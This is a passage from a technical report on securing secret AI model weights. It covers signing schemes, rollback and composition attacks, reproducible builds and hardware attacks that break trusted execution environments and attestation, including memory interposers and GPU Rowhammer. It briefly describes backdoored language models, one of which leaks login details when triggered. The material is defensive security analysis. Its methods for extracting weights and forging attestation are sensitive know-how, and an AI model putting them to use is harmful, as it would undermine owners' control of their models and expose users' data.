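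Another option is to have no long-lived key at all. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, works this way. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account.
2. A service called Fulcio checks the login and issues a certificate for one signature.
3. The signer signs the file.
4. A public log called Rekor records the certificate and the signature.

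There is no key to steal from a forgotten backup, but anyone who takes over the account, or an automated build process that has its own login, can sign in its owner's name. The login provider and Fulcio also become part of the trusted computing base. This method is still clearly better than keeping a key file on a build server, but an owner who fears attack by a state may not want to rely on an outside login service.

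None of these places helps if the people who approve a program don't know what they are signing. An engineer at an offline HSM usually sees only a hash. If the hash comes from a compromised build server, the engineer will sign the attacker's program.

### Requiring two of three keys

An owner can give three people a key each and require signatures from two of them. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each key, and the three chances are independent. The attacker needs exactly two keys or all three:

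3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

The scheme therefore has a 0.725% chance of failing, about a seventh of the risk with a single key. The 5% is only an example, since nobody has good figures for this risk.

The calculation depends heavily on the keys being compromised independently. Suppose one administrator manages the computers of two key holders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the administrator's account and getting both keys at once. The probability of failure is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or about 5.7%, which is worse than using one key without such an administrator. Even if the account has only a 1% chance of compromise, the total is about 1.7%, more than twice the original 0.725%.

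Sharing other parts has the same effect, as when three HSMs are the same model with the same flaw, or three key holders all rely on one build server for the hash. An owner should therefore look for anything the key holders have in common before adding a fourth.

Requiring more keys also makes it easier to lose the ability to sign. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that an attacker obtains each key and a separate 5% chance that its holder loses it.

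| Rule | Attacker can sign | Owner can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring signatures from all three keys is much safer against forgery than requiring two, but one lost key then stops all updates, including urgent security fixes. Requiring two of the three is usually the better compromise.

How the owner divides the key also matters. With Shamir's secret sharing, the parties rebuild the whole key on one machine to use it, and an attacker who controls that machine at the time can copy it. With three separate keys, the keys never have to be in one place, but every verifier must be set up to require two signatures. Threshold signing avoids both problems because each party calculates part of the signature with its own share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature that even a simple chip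 can check.

Thiergart and colleagues ask that two people approve operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two must hold the highest of their draft's five clearance levels. They want cryptography or an approval system to enforce these rules, because they doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to counter the strongest states. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, also suggests rotating these duties so that two people have less opportunity to conspire.

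### Why the host should not be the one to check

If the host checks the signature on a program before sending it to the accelerator, an attacker who controls the host can delete the check, replace the public key with their own, or check the approved program and then send a different one. The accelerator can't verify that the check took place.

If the accelerator checks the program's signature, the attacker's control of the host is much less useful. The accelerator copies the program into memory that the host cannot change, computes the hash of that copy, and checks the signature with a public key that the host cannot replace. It must copy the program before checking it, because otherwise the host could swap the program between the two steps. A compromised host can still withhold the program, which stops the model but doesn't reveal the weights.

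For firmware, the manufacturer puts the public key into the chip at the factory. The owner's programs are harder, because someone has to load the owner's public key after the chip is sold, and whoever can do this could also load a different key. The accelerator could include the loaded key in its attestation report. The KMS would then release the key that decrypts the weights only to accelerators whose report contains the owner's public key.

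If an owner's accelerators cannot check such programs, the KMS can check them instead, which also means the host no longer makes the decision. But the KMS checks only once, so it misses code that a program loads later.

Checks on the host still help if someone altered a file before it reached an uncompromised server, but they are often missing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign their models, but operators still have to set up the signature check on downloads by hand. Red Hat distributes a tool that adds the check automatically under Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. The tool covers only programs with a certain label, so anyone who can start a program without the label can presumably avoid the check.

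### Old versions with valid signatures

In a rollback attack, the attacker replaces the current version of a file with an older one that has a known flaw but whose signature is still valid. "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", described in the section on key release, does this with programs in a TEE. Firmware, weights and permissions are also vulnerable to rollback.

A chip can keep a firmware version counter in fuses, so that the counter can only increase, and refuse any firmware with a lower number. The manufacturer can't lower the counter again, so customers can't go back to the old firmware if the new version turns out to be faulty. It is therefore sensible to test a new version for a while before raising the counter, although attackers can still exploit the flaw in the old version during that time.

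An attacker might restore an earlier version of the model weights that has weaker safeguards. The owner can include a version number in the signed information, but the loading program must get the current number from a source the host does not control, such as the KMS. The owner can also disable the old version's decryption key, which works as long as no attacker has already obtained the key.

Permissions can have an expiry date, but the host often sets the clock, so an attacker who controls the host can turn the clock back and reuse an expired permission. To prevent this, the verifier can get the time from a server it trusts, or send a nonce and accept only a permission that contains it.

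Sigstore's one-time certificates don't prevent rollback. The log shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a signature from two years ago still passes. Sigstore allows this so that users can verify old software. An owner who wants to retire a version has to tell the verifiers separately.

### Approved operations in a harmful order

Even if all programs are current and correctly signed, a compromised host may be able to run them in an order that leaks data (a composition attack). An attacker could, for example, combine four operations that AI programs commonly use:

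1. Fill a matrix (a table of numbers) with zeros.
2. Set the numbers on its diagonal to 1, which makes it the identity matrix, I.
3. Multiply it by a matrix of weights, W.
4. Return the result to the user.

Because I × W = W, the result is an exact copy of the weights. Encrypting the result for the user doesn't help if the attacker is also a user. A limit on outgoing data does slow the attacker. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, at one byte per weight, takes about 13 minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s. The example model is as large as 10,000 such matrices, so the limit slows this theft as much as any other.

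Reviewers can't examine every order in which approved operations could run. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three steps and 100 million of four, before considering the data.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having firmware check the sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC's task attestation, or merging many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel (see the section on chips). Checking the sequence suits a service that runs the same model all day better than researchers.

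The host cannot insert an identity matrix halfway through a fused kernel. It could still run several fused kernels in an unexpected order, so the draft requires the owner to verify that they don't leak data in combination either. Five kernels allow only 125 sequences of three steps, which makes verification much more realistic than with 100 separate operations.

The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for the expected work, including ordinary use of a model. It also calls for continuous checks of attestation reports and for logs that reveal tampering. These measures might expose an attack in progress, but they don't replace a restriction on what the accelerator will run.

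### Does the signed program match its source code?

An attacker who controls the build server doesn't need the signing key, because they can add malicious code while the server builds the program, and the owner then signs the result. Reviewing the source code doesn't reveal this, because the source is unchanged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target". They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that a build environment for TEE programs downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone with access to the network could have replaced the tools.

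With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Other parties can then check the owner's program:

1. The owner gives them the source code and a list of the exact tools and settings.
2. The owner builds the program and publishes its hash.
3. Each party builds the program on its own machines.
4. The parties compare their hashes with the published one and throw away their own copies.

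If each key holder in a two-of-three signing scheme builds the program independently and signs only when the hashes match, an attacker has to compromise at least two build environments.

Every stage of the build has to be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three: compiling the program, packing it into a container image, and turning that image into one for the TEE. A date that one tool writes into the file is enough to change the hash. Such problems can be solved on a large scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in a version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, are reproducible after about a decade of work.

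If an owner can't make the build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source. Another option is a ready-made program from a third party, with published evidence that others have checked it. Both require more trust in someone's judgement than comparing hashes does.

Even if a build is reproducible, someone has to review the source code and the build tools. The source code could be harmful, and if all parties use the same compromised compiler, they get the same malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the necessary libraries, so that there is less to review.

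Public logs make secret signing easier to detect. Without them, an owner, or a thief with the signing key, could secretly sign a program for a single server that differs from the published one. If verifiers accept only signatures that appear in a public log whose entries nobody can delete, every version they accept leaves a permanent record. Outsiders can rebuild each logged program from its source, and an entry without matching source is a reason for alarm.

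The log doesn't prevent anyone from signing, and it helps only if someone reads it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it. A company that keeps its code secret can use a private log and give auditors access, but then everyone else has to trust the auditors.

### The state of model-signing standards

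The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signing program lists each of a model's files with its hash, then signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the owner doesn't have to change or repack the weights.

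The list should include the configuration and other files as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes unsigned templates, the files that arrange a user's input for the model, while the signed weights stay the same. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. According to the paper, publishers on open model platforms rarely do this.

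OMS lets the owner sign with a plain key, a company's own certificates, or Sigstore's keyless method. It also supports PKCS#11, a common interface to HSMs. The owner can also use a private Sigstore system, which is useful for secret models because an entry in a public log could reveal that a new model exists.

The person who verifies a model has to say whose signature they expect, because an attacker can easily produce a valid signature in their own name. In the examples for Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, the user enters the signer's identity and login provider.

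Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue with the OMS standard since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle platform has also integrated the standard. But the signing software is still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, is labelled "Alpha".

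These efforts mainly cover published models, where users worry about false copies. An owner of secret weights can use the same format inside the company to make sure its servers load the right version. More ambitious proposals are further from use. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer, but the task force has not adopted it.

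### When the signed weights are not the ones that run

Many users run a quantized model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. Quantizing changes the file, so the signature on the original weights no longer applies. Whoever made the smaller file can sign it, but Liu and Tsai stress that this proves only who made it. The signature doesn't show that the file comes from the original weights.

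In a study of 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, none included enough detail about how its files were made for someone else to repeat the process exactly. One reason is that the file format, GGUF, has no field for this information.

Others can often reproduce the files, and so verify them, once the missing information is available. In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details: how the compiler combines multiplications and additions, which affects rounding, and how strongly the maker had compressed each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting removed the differences between the tested machines and worsened the model's predictions by only about 0.06%.

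Exact reproduction matters because approximate comparisons can miss tampering. In tests, small random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences, and a targeted change could also escape detection. Even exact reproduction doesn't reveal a backdoor in the original weights.

Outsiders can't repeat the quantization of secret weights, because they would need the original weights. But a second team inside the company can repeat it, and sign the quantized file only if its hash matches that of their own result.

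### The advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice for companies that run open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies recommend that users "establish provenance before behavior". A user should first check the signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the user should record its integrity as an open risk.

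This order makes sense because a signature check detects any change to a signed file, however small, while a tester could easily miss a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Help Net Security mentions an experiment in which the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model encountered a certain trigger, it handed over a project's login details. In another experiment, by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, planting a backdoor required changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

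But the check only shows whether the file matches what the developer signed. If the developer's training process was compromised, a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature, so the tests of behaviour remain necessary. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released tools for such tests, called Model Risk Bench, in December 2026.

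The advice is for users of published weights, which don't need to be kept secret. An owner of secret weights can run the same checks in the same order, but also has to encrypt the weights and control who receives the key.

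## How have hardware protections been broken?

A model owner who releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation report assumes that nobody can copy the processor's signing key. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to copy such a key from a fully updated Intel system.

### How TEE.fail works

In *Poster*, a summary of their attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. They used it to record the encrypted data travelling between the processor and the memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a malicious host already has.

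The researchers tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, both with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form until the key changes. An attacker without the key can't decrypt a recorded value but can recognise it when it appears again at that address.

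That is enough to reveal a signing key. The signing software fills a table with intermediate results, then picks entries from it according to the digits of a secret number. If the table has 16 entries, each pick reveals 4 bits, so 64 picks reveal a 256-bit number. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like in encrypted form and recognised the entries as the program picked them. They needed to observe only one signature to work out the key.

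Copying the weights themselves this way would be much harder. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, or 16 parameters in the 1 TB example, and each block has far too many possible values to list in advance. The equipment also observed only one of the server's many memory channels. However, HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

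Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on the Intel key that the researchers extracted. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. With it, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer without a TEE. The machine they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier that requires the latest security updates would have accepted that machine.

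The researchers achieved less against AMD. They extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine, but not the key AMD's chip uses to sign attestation reports. The attack worked with AMD's newest protection, ciphertext hiding, switched on. That protection stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but not a device attached to the memory itself.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted the same data differently at every write. But it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel gave up the varying encryption to reach 1 terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. When TEE.fail was disclosed, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

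### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. They took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged Intel report. The checks succeeded, although the workload ran outside any TEE. They demonstrated this with two applications, a tool for interactive programming and a user interface for a language model. Both used dstack, software from the Phala network for running programs in TDX.

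The attack works because the GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the server presenting it. The verifier relies on the processor's TEE to link the two. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as calling confidential virtual machines the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

Someone who sends private messages to such a service would wrongly believe that its operator can't read them. The owner of secret weights could have them stolen. Suppose the KMS for the 1 TB example requires a TDX report and an NVIDIA report. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge the TDX report, borrow the NVIDIA report, and include their own temporary public key. The KMS would then encrypt the data key for the attacker. An attacker who also had the encrypted file could decrypt it on any computer.

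The researchers did not try this with a company's secret weights, but a related attack, WireTap, obtained a similarly protected secret. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret, a blockchain network. The network then sent them a secret that it shares only with approved machines. A KMS likewise checks that a machine is approved before releasing a data key.

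Chuang and colleagues also got Secret's master key without forging a report, by extracting another key directly from the program in the TEE. All the network's approved machines share the master key, so breaking one was enough to get it. An owner who copies a KMS key to several TEEs to protect it against loss takes the same risk.

An accelerator that excludes the processor from its trusted computing base, like the Ascend-CC prototype, would avoid the problem of stolen processor keys. The KMS could then ignore the processor's report, and the attacker would have to extract the accelerator's own key.

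### Why a stolen key works far from the opened machine

A forged report passes almost every check in normal key release because a KMS can check only the messages it receives. The certificates are valid because the stolen key is one that Intel certified. The attacker writes the report after receiving the nonce, so it contains the correct nonce. They copy the measurements from the approved program and state that debugging is off. Only a check for revoked certificates might expose the forgery.

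The attacker can therefore buy a server with the same type of processor and extract its key at home, without going near the owner's servers. If the KMS accepts every genuine Intel processor, guards at the owner's data centre can't prevent this attack.

Three checks can limit the damage:

| Check by the KMS | Key from a server that the attacker bought | Key from one of the owner's servers |
|---|---|---|
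| Revocation | Works once the manufacturer knows about the theft | Works once the manufacturer knows about the theft |
| List of known processors | Rejects the forged report | Accepts the forged report |
| Proof of location | Rejects the report, unless the attacker can fake the location too | Rejects use outside the data centre, with the same exception |

Revocation is the weakest of these measures against a careful thief, because Intel won't know which key the thief has. Intel could revoke the certificates of every affected processor, but this would also shut out the honest owners.

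The list of known processors is probably the most useful check for an owner of valuable weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in physically secure places, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines. A company with a few hundred servers can keep such a list fairly easily, though it has to update the list whenever it replaces a processor. A second person must approve additions, as with any other change to the KMS policy.

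Proof of location is newer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes "data center execution assurance", which ties a virtual machine's report to a known platform in a data centre. Such a scheme can combine the processor's report with evidence from a separate security chip. It can also measure how quickly the machine answers, since relaying the exchange through another building adds delay. The cloud provider may also have to confirm which machines belong to it, and the model's owner would then have to trust that confirmation.

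Ordinary attestation shows which software is running, but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attested TLS uses an attestation report to authenticate an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine while the user believed they had reached the genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

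### Other attacks through the memory slot

TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on the older DDR4 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a fourth attack, which works on DDR5 and can change what a protected machine reads from memory. The costs in the table cover parts but not the researchers' time.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Systems | Result |
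|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Extracted Intel's attestation key and a program's signing key on AMD |
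| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, then control of the server's software, including its BIOS (start-up software) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Read protected memory and forged measurements on TDX; more limited effects on AMD |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it. Battering RAM redirects the processor to a different place in memory. The attacker switches on the redirection after the server has started, when the usual checks for it are over (Keysight, 2025).

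DDRop makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor later reads old data and treats it as current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor has no way to check whether it is the latest version.

On TDX, this let the researchers take over the tables that set which memory each virtual machine can access. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory unencrypted, and restore the original state. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Customers can't detect the attack from the attestation report, which stays the same.

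In a second demonstration, the researchers started their own virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed the false measurement with its real key. TDX's stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents the first attack but not the second.

DDRop doesn't give an attacker a signing key to use elsewhere, so each false report has to come from the tampered server. A list of known processors therefore protects against a server the attacker bought, but not against tampering with a server on the list. In the design with two TEEs, an attacker who tampered with a listed server could take the weights or their data key from its memory, or undo the GPU's isolation.

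### Attacks with software alone

Locking the server room does not stop attacks that need no physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how software alone could extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but a KMS that still accepts it could face forged attestation reports, as it could after TEE.fail. The keys also depend on the firmware version, so a thief with the secret may also be able to claim newer firmware than the processor has.

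Two more attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP became widely known in November 2026:

- In Mior, the attacker diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device under their control while the server starts. The start-up checks succeed, but important memory protections remain switched off. According to *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge a valid attestation report.
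- In Skyfall, privileged software recovers data that a protected virtual machine left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD has given the flaw an official number, CVE-2026-40671.

Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, as Khandelwal writes in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. The researchers demonstrated them only in the laboratory. But a TEE is supposed to withstand this kind of attacker, so the manufacturer can't dismiss these attacks for requiring physical access to the hardware.

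### GPUBreach and the accelerator's own memory

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software attack on the GPU rather than the CPU. It uses Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. The attack flipped a bit in the tables that determine which parts of the GPU's memory a program may use. The attacking program could then read and change all of that memory, including other programs' data.

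In one test, Lin and colleagues recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges carried out by another program on the GPU. The success rate was low mainly because each key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, whereas weights stay there for as long as the model runs. They also extracted weights from a language model in continuous use, which is more worrying for a model's owner.

The attack worked under these conditions:

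- The GPU was an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, a model for workstations that some cloud providers also rent out.
- Error correction (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. The researchers found two cloud providers that had it off by default.
- The attacker could run their own program on the same GPU as the victim. They did not need administrator rights.
- The GPU and processor shared a common range of memory addresses, a feature called unified virtual memory.

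Finding a suitable bit took about three hours, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average. The researchers also used the GPU to take over the whole computer, despite a standard protection that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach.

None of this shows that an H100 or B300 in confidential mode is vulnerable. Those GPUs use HBM, a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on it when Lin and colleagues wrote. The researchers list the effect of confidential mode as "Unknown". But NVIDIA says in a security notice that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected by Rowhammer, so an owner can't rule out a future version of the attack.

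An owner can already make such an attack less likely by leaving ECC on, not sharing the GPUs that hold the weights, and letting only approved programs run on them. ECC slowed the tested type of GPU by up to 10%, and Rowhammer can sometimes flip more bits at once than ECC can detect.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an attack through the motherboard, that it plans no fixes for this reason. Intel responded similarly to the TEE.fail attack. Both companies took the same position on DDRop a year later, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

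Chuang and colleagues cite documents from before the attacks in which Intel and AMD said that their TEEs do not fully protect against physical access. The companies designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is responsible for keeping intruders out.

De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. They say an attacker could gain access through a dishonest technician, tampering during the server's delivery, or a government that compels the provider to cooperate. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) takes the same position.

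The objection is convincing as a criticism of how companies sell these products, but an owner still has to plan around the exclusion. The parts for any of the four memory attacks fit within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, so cost will deter almost no one. The server is protected by the difficulty of reaching it and the expertise the attack requires. DDRop's designs and code are public, which reduces the expertise needed.

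The manufacturers' position is reasonable in a guarded data centre that the owner controls. The owner can require two people for every server visit, inspect memory modules on delivery and record who opened which rack. These measures work only if the KMS also rejects processors outside the building, because otherwise an attacker can use a key taken from a server at home. A state that recruits two technicians or tampers with a delivery remains a threat.

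In a rented cloud, the model's owner has to rely on the provider's guards and procedures, and usually can't inspect the servers. Large providers probably protect their buildings well against outsiders. The TEE does help against a provider's administrator who works remotely, except one who uses software attacks such as Mior. But the owner still has to trust the provider, and avoiding that is often the reason for paying for confidential mode. An owner who fears a government could compel the provider should treat physical access as likely.

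Better hardware may eventually narrow this gap. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would end SGX after its next server processors, Diamond Rapids, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel also plans to improve TDX's attestation, but Intel gave no dates and did not cite security as a reason for ending SGX. Better attestation alone would not fix the memory encryption; *TEE Anchor* says that would take new processor hardware.

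Because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their protections, the owner of the weights has very little protection when the server is in a customer's building. The customer can open the server at any time, keep it open for weeks and try again after a failure. Restricting the weights to a list of known processors doesn't help, because the customer's server has to be on the list. Unless the server has a case that detects opening and erases the keys, the owner should assume that a determined customer can eventually get the weights.

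## What changes when the model runs on someone else's machine?

Some organisations won't send their data to a model owner's data centre, so they ask AI companies to install the model on computers the organisations control, for example in a sovereign cloud, which keeps everything within one country's borders. Pogorelec writes that once the weights have left the owner's computers, the owner has no technical way to enforce the contract. Companies also put models in phones, cars and medical devices, which gives every buyer the weights in some form. An opponent may capture other equipment, such as a server in an embassy.

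In all these cases, whoever physically has the machine (the holder) has unlimited time to attack it, and can often buy another of the same type after ruining one. The owner's guards are elsewhere, and an egress limit doesn't help because the holder runs the network and can also remove the drives. If the owner tries to withdraw a permission, the holder can block the message by unplugging the network cable.

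The owner still controls the release of the key, but has to release it before the machine can run the model.

### NVIDIA's design for self-hosted models

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how a company can host another company's secret model on its own servers. The weights arrive encrypted, and a confidential virtual machine receives the key after attestation (see the section on cloud software). The two companies agree on signed files, expected measurements, permitted network routes and logging rules, but don't have to show each other all their source code. If the stakes are high, they can add an outside audit.

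| Party | What it controls | What the design withholds from it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner | The weights, the approved program and the conditions for key release | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| The customer | Who may use the model, where answers go, outgoing traffic and logs | Readable weights and their keys |
| The operator of the servers | Hardware, firmware updates, network and storage | Readable weights, their keys and the memory of the running program |
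| The supplier of the confidential-computing software | The start-up of the virtual machine and the attestation tools | The keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| The key-release authority | The expected measurements, the release policy and the KMS or HSM | Administration of the servers |

If the customer is also the operator, it controls both the network exits and the logs, so the owner can neither limit how much is stolen nor see the traffic that would reveal the theft. The owner should at least make sure that the customer is not also the key-release authority, which can approve a program that copies out the weights.

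The design protects against an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, a thief who copies weights from a disk, and someone who searches the usual stores for keys or attaches ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA excludes these threats:

- physical attacks and side channels;
- flaws in the program that runs the model;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service;
- a malicious program from the model's owner, and applications that log users' data.

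The last item mainly endangers the customer's data, while the others endanger the weights. A hostile customer is well placed to exploit the first two because the server is in their building. They can attach an interposer to its memory, and they can send specially built inputs to the program day and night until one triggers a bug, with nobody from the owner's company watching.

NVIDIA also trusts the operator to keep the service available. In an ordinary cloud this only risks outages, but a customer running the model in their own building could block the network to prevent their access from being withdrawn. A second version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for programs that run under Kubernetes, has the same exclusions.

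This design is sensible when the customer is a bank or hospital with a reputation to lose. The main threats are then a curious administrator and an intruder on the network, and the design addresses both. It gives much less protection to a model owner who suspects the customer itself.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI programs inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 for owners who have to hand over their weights. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says in Pogorelec's report that the WCM "protects the model from the customer". The owner signs a set of conditions that a machine must meet before the weights can be decrypted. A key broker checks the processor's attestation evidence, and the accelerator's if the conditions require it, before releasing the key.

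The exchange is the ordinary key release covered in the section on cloud software, with a standard, signed description of the conditions. This lets both the owner and the customer verify what they agreed on without building their own format for each contract.

The owner can also withdraw access later if the conditions change. If a machine has to request the key again, the broker refuses. A program that is already running has the key in memory, so it stops only if the owner has written it to request permission regularly, and to delete the key and the weights if permission is refused or no reply arrives.

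The public evidence for WCM is limited. All 91 cases in its test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Passing these tests shows only that the logic works as written, so an owner still has to test the actual hardware.

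OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. But the company acknowledges that WCM can't detect evidence signed with an extracted key, which a customer could spend months trying to obtain.

### Tessera: decrypting next to the accelerator

In phones and in small computers for cars and robots, the processor and the accelerator usually share one memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes an attack on one such computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, that located the weights of three small models in memory and copied every byte. The attack needed no software flaw, only administrator rights, which buyers can often get on their own devices.

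Tessera is a design for a chip that would keep the weights encrypted in the shared memory. Nobody has manufactured it yet. It uses two kinds of keys:

- Device key: The manufacturer gives each device its own pair of RSA keys and burns the private one into fuses. Only a separate security processor on the chip can use it.
- Model key: The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit AES key. The developer then wraps this key with the device's public key, together with a hash that identifies the approved application.

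To load the model, the operating system passes the wrapped model key to the security processor. The security processor unwraps the key and checks that the application requesting it is approved. It then sends the key directly to a decryption circuit over a connection inside the chip, so the operating system never has the readable key.

The decryption circuit sits between the memory and the accelerator and handles 64 bytes at a time. It calculates a mask from the model key, a number for the model and the memory address, then combines the mask with the encrypted data to recover the weights. Because the mask doesn't depend on the data, the circuit can calculate it while the data is arriving from memory. The readable weights exist only in the accelerator's internal memory, which holds a few megabytes. Hardware wipes this memory before another program can use the accelerator.

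On three existing computers, Naskar measured 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds to calculate a mask in software and 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, so the mask should be ready before the data arrives. From such measurements, Naskar projects a speed of 22.1 gigabytes per second, or 98.4% of what the memory can deliver. The projection uses a simplified model that ignores, for instance, other parts of the chip competing for the memory. A real chip would probably be somewhat slower, but the gap between the two delays is wide enough to make the idea plausible.

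The design has two other gaps. AES produces only 16 bytes of mask at a time, so each 64-byte piece needs four different inputs, but Naskar's formula gives only one. A manufacturer would have to add the other three to avoid repeating a mask. The encryption also doesn't detect changes, so someone with access to the memory chips could alter the weights and make the model fail in dangerous ways. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production.

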